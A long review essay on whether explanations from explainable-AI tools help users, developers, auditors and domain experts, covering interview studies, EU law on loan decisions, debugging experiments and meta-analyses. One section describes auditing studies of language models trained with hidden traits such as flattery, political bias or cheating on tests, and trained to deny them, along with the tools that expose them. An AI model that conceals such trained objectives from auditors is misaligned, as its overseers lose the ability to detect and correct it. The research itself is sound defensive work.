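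For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with the information they received, using a scenario and a mock-up screen. The doctors had to choose a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and the teachers had to place pupils in computer science courses. Participants described how they would proceed, so they did not need to know technical terms. From the transcripts, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 60 actions and 12 categories of information.

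| Theme | Categories of information |
|---|---|
| What the model does with the data | The inputs behind an output, outcomes for different inputs |
| How its creators made it | Technical specification and accuracy, the creators' assumptions about users, data sources |
| The user's surroundings | Trusted outside references, the qualifications of the creators and other users, other users' experiences, relationships with other users |
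| Accountability | Ways to get help or give feedback, consequences for the user, consequences for others |

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations mainly serve the first theme. But participants most often mentioned outside references they could check the recommendation against, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards. They also cared about what would happen after they reported a problem. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said waiting a semester for a correction would destroy her faith in the system.

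Most of the actions in the catalogue are hard to observe. The researchers counted 2,190 mentions of "mental state actions", such as comparing an output with other knowledge or trusting the system more, compared with 270 mentions of actions outside the system, such as calling a pharmacist, and 200 of actions within it. Counting a change of belief as an action makes sense when the belief leads to a better choice later, but it also means that an explanation is actionable if it persuades a doctor to trust a wrong dose.

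The catalogue is most useful for stating what an explanation should achieve. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a risk score that helps child-welfare workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Its developers might expect the score to change workers' decisions, then learn that the workers mainly want to consult a colleague and share their reasons. The developers could redesign the system to support these consultations and check whether they happen. The 14 participants only described what they would do, so the links between information and actions are hypotheses to test in this way.

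### Nearly everyone asked for a dialogue

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had already used explanation methods like LIME or SHAP in their work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who used the tools to study models of financial decisions such as loan approval. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

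When the researchers asked what features explanations should have, 24 of the 26 participants brought up some form of interactive dialogue unprompted. One of the other two also wanted it when asked directly. Participants imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague, asking follow-up questions without having to write code. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. Users would then avoid the selection problem that Vlases and Morrison describe, but the designer of the dialogue would still have to solve it.

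Twenty-four participants also disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and the same number wanted to find this out through dialogue. This second request is harder to meet because a fluent answer could easily sound more certain than the attribution behind it, and for many questions researchers have not agreed on what a correct attribution would be.

The demand for dialogue is strong evidence of dissatisfaction with single, fixed explanations. Most participants raised the idea unprompted, so they weren't just agreeing with the interviewer. But the question didn't require them to consider trade-offs, and none of them had a working dialogue system to try. They were also experienced users of explanation tools. Other users, such as a loan officer with many applications to review, may not want a conversation about each application.

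### What the law requires the bank to explain

Some requirements apply whether or not any user asks for them. In the EU, those for the loan model come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and legal scholars argued for years about whether it was binding.

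In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice answered much of that question using Article 15 instead, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. It ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

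The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 13 requires the provider, who develops the system, to give the deployer, who uses it, the information needed to interpret and use its output. A bank that built its own model would be both provider and deployer. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain to an affected person the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right to this explanation also covers decisions in which a human took part, according to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*. It could therefore help a loan applicant when a bank officer made the final decision, a case that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover.

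The dates for these duties have changed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for uses such as credit assessment now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 13 is in those sections.

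It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it is in a later chapter. If the Act's general starting date still governs it, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are among the postponed sections.

| Provision | Who must act | Who is owed it | What they are owed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Bank | Applicant | An intelligible account of how an automated decision used his data | In force |
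| GDPR, Article 22 | Bank | Applicant | Human intervention and a chance to contest an automated decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of the model | Bank, as deployer | Information for interpreting and using the output | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Bank, as deployer | Applicant | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Starting date unclear |

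For now, a refused applicant's strongest claim is therefore under the GDPR. That could change too, since a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

None of these provisions specifies an explanation method or gives the loan officer a personal right to an explanation. The officer benefits from Article 13 only if the bank passes on the provider's information in a form she can use.

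### Legal experts judge four explanations of a refused loan

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether existing explanation methods could satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty people, received nine completed questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts acted as a bank's internal legal consultant and saw explanations for two refused customers, one correctly and one incorrectly predicted by the model to be high-risk.

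The researchers chose explanation methods to cover as many questions as possible from a later version of Liao and colleagues' question bank. Every expert saw a global SHAP ranking and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, counterfactual examples from DiCE, and rules from LORE. LORE gives one rule for the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Main judgement |
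|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Unclear to an average customer and inadequate for contesting a decision |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Divided on contesting, but clearly inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| DiCE | 6 | Adequate for contesting by a small majority, but inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| LORE | 4 | Divided on clarity, with too little information about the reasons |

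The experts did not find any method as a whole compliant with the GDPR. Many considered the explanations hard to understand, and several suggested plain text instead of plots. Their answers were nearly the same for the correct and the mistaken prediction. One expert thought the counterfactual examples would please a customer who wanted to reapply, but could not see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. This criticism resembles Górski's argument that the bank owes applicants a legal justification as well as a technical account.

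This is a problem for schemes that match tools to questions, because the methods did match questions in the question bank. A DiCE example can show the applicant what to change without showing whether the lender was allowed to refuse him. The legal task requires comparing the model's behaviour with a rule, and the methods describe only the behaviour.

With nine experts, the differences between methods are only suggestive, and four opinions are little evidence about LORE. The experts were also guessing what an average customer would understand. They gave these judgements without the guidance of the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, whose example of varying the applicant's data resembles what DiCE produces. The ruling may therefore make counterfactual explanations easier to defend in court, but it does not show that applicants understand them or can use them to contest a refusal successfully.

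### Why a stated preference need not predict a benefit

People can describe what confuses them, but they have difficulty judging which explanation improves their decisions. A loan officer seldom finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a SHAP chart made her follow the score more often when it was wrong, she would see few of the resulting mistakes and might well keep preferring the chart. The clinicians in the hospital had a similar problem, since a firm diagnosis may take a year or more.

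Users may also like an explanation for reasons other than improving their decisions. Hanne said that being able to check the model's output mattered to her in itself because she would be accountable for the final decision. A loan officer may like a list of reasons because it helps her justify a refusal to the customer. These are real uses, but her preference is not evidence that the list makes lending more accurate. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

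Elicitation can still settle what the comparison should measure. In the hospital, it corrected the team's idea of the task. The clinicians wanted to check a prediction against their own view of the video, so testing how well they understood the network's internals would have measured the wrong thing. Elicitation can also rule out tools before anyone tests them. If officers have three minutes for each application, a display that takes ten minutes to read will not work, however accurate it is. Nor will an explanation built on inputs that applicants do not recognise.

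Some needs do not require an experiment on decision quality. An applicant with proof of a clerical error needs an address to send it to, and the bank can check whether he found the address. Legal duties to explain apply whether or not an explanation improves decisions, but the bank should still test whether applicants understand what it sends them.

For the remaining needs, the developer can turn what people say into a prediction, as Mansi and colleagues suggest. Suppose officers say they would phone an applicant if they knew one missed payment had caused his refusal. The developer could show that information to half the officers, then count the calls, the record errors those calls uncover, and the refusals officers reverse as a result.

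## What serves developers and auditors

Developers are the main audience for explanations in both Bhatt and colleagues' interviews and the question bank of Holistic Explainable AI. They may also be the audience best served, since they have the training to read the output and the access to act on it. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model, giving people an explanation tool and counting how many find the fault.

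### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company and identified six common problems in their work. The researchers then built all six problems into a task for 11 data scientists, who received census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants got a generalised additive model with its plots, and five got a gradient-boosting model with SHAP. All of them had a printed tutorial and time to explore before answering ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems.

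| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees among three names for the same thing | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four crude bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
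| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The scoring was lenient, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing a problem. The two problems that most people noticed required little help from the tool. One required only knowing that the data are from 1994, and the other that 20 errors are too few to learn much from. The 11 participants had 44 chances between them to notice the four problems in the inputs, and did so 11 times. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

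The false ages made the model's predictions spike at 38. In an additive model the curve for age is the model's actual rule, so the plot showed the spike correctly. One participant noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, who had SHAP, ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test was bound to agree, because it used the same faulty records as the model. The impossibility theorems are about answers that an attribution does not contain, but here the evidence was on the screen and most people either missed it or explained it away.

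Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download. Two others used them too little, one after realising that SHAP's numbers did not mean what they had seemed to.

### A survey with scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Respondents saw the results of commands run by earlier participants and could not explore for themselves. About half saw the real explanations, and the others saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

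The scrambled versions made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but people did not rate it as less ready for deployment or voice more suspicions about it. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% of respondents rated the model low for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds were in favour. One respondent, looking at a scrambled SHAP chart, built a plausible story about education, marriage and race to justify the prediction.

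Each plot has an axis for a score, such as the SHAP value. Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score for explanations of one prediction, and 1.9% for explanations of the whole model. About half did not understand it at all, and many of them mistook it for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. This supports using readable models, although the two groups also used different software packages, whose design may explain some of the difference. However, the additive model's users were no more likely to express suspicion or to hold the model back, and developers need to question oddities such as a spike in a curve as well as read the curve correctly.

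### Defects that show in a heatmap, and defects that do not

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested feature attribution, usually a heatmap over the picture, to see which kinds of defects it can reveal in image classifiers. They built models with four defects and recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

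| Defect | What the heatmaps showed | How the testers judged the model |
|---|---|---|
| The background gives away the answer | The background stood out | Ratings varied widely, with no clear rejection |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Much the same picture whether an image's label was right or wrong | Rejected it, mostly for its wrong predictions |
| Random weights in the network's last layers | With some methods, almost no change | Rejected it, mostly for its wrong predictions |
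| Inputs unlike the training data | Sometimes a normal-looking picture | Rejected it for its wrong predictions |

To create the first defect, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that had no animal in them. The researchers then tried fifteen attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, and compared each method's heatmap for the full image with its heatmap for the background alone. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Two of the fifteen methods scored below 0.1 on a stricter test, which compared their heatmaps with one that put all its weight on the background. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that attributions can identify this defect, and the figures support this for most of the methods.

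The heatmaps helped the testers much less than one would expect from the similarity scores. Most said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model. With one method, Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the defective model and the sound one. The other three defects led to visibly wrong breed predictions, and the testers relied on those errors. A loan officer or auditor would not have that help, since a wrong credit score looks like any other score until the borrower repays or defaults.

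SHAP may not help a developer find wrong labels when preparing data. The similarity between heatmaps for correctly and wrongly labelled images was 0.73 or higher with every method tested. The paper suggests that methods that rank training records by influence may suit this job better.

### When nobody says what to look for

In that experiment, the researchers knew about the sky and the bamboo when they examined the heatmaps. A developer usually doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore compared known and unknown faults. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made one class recognisable by a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model f relied on the signal, they used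 a score:

spurious score = P( f(x with the signal added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here j is the class that the signal indicates. The score is the share of images from other classes whose predicted class switches to j when the signal is added. Models above 0.85 counted as defective, and models below 0.1 as normal.

Attribution methods highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images containing it. All the methods struggled with the blur, which the paper classes as non-visible, unlike the tag and the stripes. Attributions also often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag is a reason to test the model, not proof of a fault. The spurious score is one such test. Developers can compute it without an explanation method by adding the tag and running the model again, but they have to think of the tag first.

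The evidence on unknown faults is less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion. The researchers compared heatmaps from defective and normal models on images without the tag, reasoning that if the heatmaps looked alike, nothing would alert a developer to the fault. The heatmaps did differ for three of the four attribution methods, with similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to it by the paper's own guide to the scale. But a developer normally has no second model to compare, and a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

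In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
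| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the developer defines with example images, such as pictures of hospital tags. People rejected the defective model only when they used TCAV and the researchers had told them about the signals. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unknown faults, which is fair if success means rejecting the model. But among people who hadn't been told about the signals, the heatmaps lowered the defective model's rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral, and left the sound model's at 4. That drop might lead a careful developer to run more tests.

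*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It evaluates how well an explanation method itself can separate models that rely on spurious correlations from sound ones. A positive score would show that the explanations contain the necessary information. The 2020 heatmaps also contained it, but the testers who had them still hesitated.

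### Why other debugging studies succeed

Explanation tools have also had successes. A well-known demonstration from 2016 used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Two technology workers found bugs in their own code with the What-If Tool. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) watched ten machine-learning practitioners use a new explanation tool on a practical task. Most answered questions with it successfully, though they struggled with background ideas such as the probability of a class before any evidence.

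What people knew beforehand explains much of the split. One of the What-If Tool's users expected a certain input to matter in his own system, but the plot showed a flat line. Kaur and colleagues' participants had somebody else's model and data that most of them did not know, so they had no expectation for a spike at 38 to contradict. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew where to look. Han and colleagues, who also reported success, knew in advance which spurious signal they were looking for.

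The studies also define success differently. A method succeeds when its heatmap highlights the background the model is relying on, but this helps the person using it only if she notices, believes the heatmap and delays the model's release. Noticing unprompted that an explanation looks odd is also harder than answering a question about it. And a success rate can't be calculated from the success stories, because nobody knows how many What-If Tool users looked at a plot and missed a bug.

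Prior knowledge is the only one of these differences that Adebayo and colleagues tested by random assignment. Such knowledge was not enough, since people who knew about the signals and had heatmaps still gave the defective model a 3. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of faulty models and decoy datasets, and warns that results from current tests may not carry over to real projects.

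The results suggest that the bank's developer would benefit from writing down her suspicions before she opens SHAP. If she suspects that somebody filled in missing incomes with the average, she can look for a spike at that value. She could also count the applicants with exactly the average income, which is quicker and does not depend on any model.

### Experts who remain intermediates

*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) covers a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company who analysed text models, and later sessions in which seven practitioners reacted to early designs for new tools. The 18 had varied tasks but nearly identical difficulties. They struggled to turn a vague worry into a question that a method could answer, they depended on colleagues to interpret results, and their teams had no common practice. The paper describes self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates",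 who can benefit from regular teaching inside the software they use, whatever their experience with models or explanation methods.

This complicates schemes that rank people from novice to expert. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* and Mohseni et al. put developers at the top, where designers tend to offer detailed diagnostics and little guidance. If most of them are still learning how to read an explanation, designers cannot use the rank to tell who can do without a tutorial. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues reached the same conclusion about tutorials in their work with ten practitioners.

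In Kaur and colleagues' survey, however, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately. Together, the measures of background accounted for about 27% of the variation in accuracy. More experienced people were also somewhat less confident in the explanations and the models, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), and the researchers had not planned the analysis. Individuals often did not fit the pattern. A respondent with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no problems in a scrambled explanation.

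Suresh and colleagues' grid describes these people better than a single level of expertise does. Most could run SHAP, which is instrumental knowledge, but few could say what a SHAP value is, which is formal knowledge. A designer who records only "expert in machine learning" will miss this difference. The finding comes from seven people at one company, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily, but it fits what 197 survey respondents did with an axis label.

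### Auditing language models for planted traits

An auditor of the loan model can check it against a law, but an auditor of a language model often has no list of faults to look for, like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues told nothing. In auditing exercises, one team trains a hidden trait into a model and another team tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). However, human teams are scarce, and a team that already knows the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

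Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the auditor's job to an AI agent. They built 56 models with 14 hidden traits, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit these traits. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, which is generous because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was right. The agent could always chat normally with the target, and the researchers added one tool at a time, with 16 runs per target.

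| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
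| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling forces the target model to begin its answer with chosen words. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in text completion it continues a plain text outside the chat format. All three work without looking inside the model, and can bring out things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

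Tools that examine a model's internals gave mixed results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But prefilling with a second model found the same bias in 15 of 16. No internal tool helped with a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. User sampling exposed this behavior in almost every run, because the target model repeatedly generated users who said they worked at Anthropic.

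The best tool also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Some models had learned their trait from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The matching schemes do not account for training method, which an outside auditor may not know.

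Several tools revealed a trait when the researchers examined the output directly, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes. First, the agent often did not use a tool it had, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some output distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as before and pursued ideas from the summaries. Third, the agent sometimes saw the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about coding.

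Kaur and colleagues' participants also made the last mistake when they accepted the spike at 38. The comparison is limited because Sheshadri and colleagues tested no human auditors, and stronger agents may use the tools better. The traits were also deliberately added to a finished model, which may make them easier to find than problems that arise during ordinary training.

### Reading internal activity as text

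A newer kind of tool tries to spare the auditor this work of interpretation by describing a model's internal activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first receives h, the list of numbers that represents the target's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a description, z. The second sees only z and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, and the researchers measure success as

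FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

AR(z) is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average state and E is an average over many texts. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true, as long as it is useful to the second model.

The tool has helped developers find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. This is a single case chosen for publication, but the developers began with a known symptom and checked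 the explanation against the training data.

The descriptions can also contain false claims. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text are more often true. They also report that AI agents with this tool were better at finding the cause of the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model. This result covers only one model, and AuditBench gives good reason to test a tool on many.

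Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into such work. Its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. The team found it difficult to fully explain how a network works and has moved away from that aim. It has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer tracing a known fault can check a doubtful description against the training data, as with the Russian answers. A monitor has to sort far more descriptions than anyone could check by hand, and if it misses a problem, developers may have no symptom to investigate.

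## What serves domain experts who decide with a model's help

A loan officer decides on one application at a time and has to judge whether to follow the model's score, usually with no way to test the model herself. An explanation helps her if she decides better with the score and the explanation than with the score alone. Many experiments instead compare people who get both with people who get neither, so their estimate of the explanation's effect includes the effect of the score.

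### Thirty-three studies in one average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as whether a borrower would repay or whether a mushroom was edible. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each difference between groups in standard deviations:

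g = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average accuracies of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation of accuracy among individuals. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier done the same with nine articles. The table gives both sets of results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
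|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Prediction alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would mean about six more correct decisions per 100 applications, and an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more.

The two analyses agree closely, but they share some studies, so the second only partly confirms the first. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the model's confidence as an explanation in several studies, while Haag counted it as part of the plain prediction. The effect of adding an explanation also varies widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

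Even one extra correct decision in 100 may be too optimistic. Haag rated each study with a checklist from medical research, which covers problems such as unclear randomisation or excluding many participants after the experiment began. The gain over predictions alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. Haag was also more lenient than the checklist requires, and counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan.

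Explanations have a slightly clearer link with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.19. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their text and corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether explanations make the officer more accurate, since extra trust helps her only on applications the model gets right.

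### Why no type of explanation came out ahead

Haag also compared types of explanation. The average gain over predictions alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), and Haag concludes that the type of explanation alone does not account for how well people perform.

Haag tested whether one type of explanation is better on average over all tasks, whereas matching schemes are based on the claim that the best tool changes with the task. Suppose attributions raise officers' accuracy by five points when they look for errors in an applicant's file and lower it by five when they predict repayment, and counterfactual explanations do the reverse. Both types would then have an average effect of zero and Haag's test would find no difference, although choosing the right type over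 the wrong one would raise accuracy by ten points on either task. The result therefore counts against general advice such as "give experts counterfactuals" but leaves open whether tools should be matched to tasks. To settle that, researchers would have to test several tools on several tasks with the same kind of people in one experiment.

The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so it includes both harm and benefit more than twice as large as the average gain from explanations of any kind. An earlier version of the analysis, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 papers and ranked counterfactual explanations (0.17) above attributions (0.06), the reverse of the later order. The counterfactual category also includes Anchors, whose rules state what would keep a prediction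 the same rather than what would change it.

One of Haag's figures is weak evidence against large effects from matching tools to tasks. Researchers have paired tools with tasks in many ways, so if the pairing mattered greatly, results should differ greatly between studies. Five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation, and once Haag removed them, only 15% of the remaining variation reflected real differences rather than chance. But those five could be the unusually good and bad matches, and chance variation in small studies is large enough to hide moderate matching effects.

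The tasks included identifying wild bees, estimating the fat in meals, spotting toxic comments and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Results differed even among three lending studies, according to Haag's summaries. In a lending game by Bauer and colleagues, LIME explanations sometimes led participants to follow wrong predictions, and those who saw explanations were less accurate than those who saw only predictions. Jakubik and colleagues found no significant difference between plain recommendations, attributions and predicted outcomes. Goyal and colleagues found that explanations improved loan decisions overall but also drew participants closer to the model's biases.

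### Few tests with people, and fewer with experts

Most participants in this research are not domain experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Twenty tested novices, and two tested people with experience of the domain or of AI. The review covers explanations and other measures meant to improve reliance. It records positive effects in seven papers, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

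Many papers on explainable AI in healthcare don't test it with domain experts, even though experts should be easiest to find in this field because the intended users are easy to name. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases for evaluations with users and checked 274 healthcare papers in full. Of these, 84 had no user study. Another 18 tested people without the relevant knowledge, such as participants with no medical background evaluating a tool for predicting breast cancer. Only 82 papers met all the review's criteria.

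Their search terms already selected for user studies, so the share of papers without one must be higher in the field as a whole. A 2025 count by Suh and colleagues found that 128 of 18,254 explainability papers, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method with people. Their keyword search would miss studies that describe participants in unusual terms, but even several times that number would be a small share. Most cells of Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix are therefore still empty for doctors and loan officers.

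### Clinicians with a biased model

One of the larger experiments on real experts tested whether explanations help users recognize a faulty model. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a sound model or from one with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions that had influenced the prediction.

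| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Sound model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be chance. The clinicians knew far more about lungs than the quality testers in Adebayo and colleagues' study knew about dog breeds, but had similar difficulty. A heatmap marks an area of the image, but the clinician still has to work out that a model relying on that area has learned about age instead of infection. The cases were written descriptions in an online survey, so the experiment does not show what clinicians would do with a patient in front of them.

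### Tutors who overruled good advice

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Everyone read guidelines on how to praise a student and then judged whether tutors' remarks followed them. Participants saw advice from GPT-4, a language model, in several forms. The advice was right on 16 of every 20 remarks. The last two columns of the table show how often participants were wrong on the remarks that GPT-4 misjudged.

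| Display | Tutors: correct | Lay people: correct | Tutors: wrong where GPT-4 was wrong | Lay people: wrong where GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 69.6% | 71.4% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

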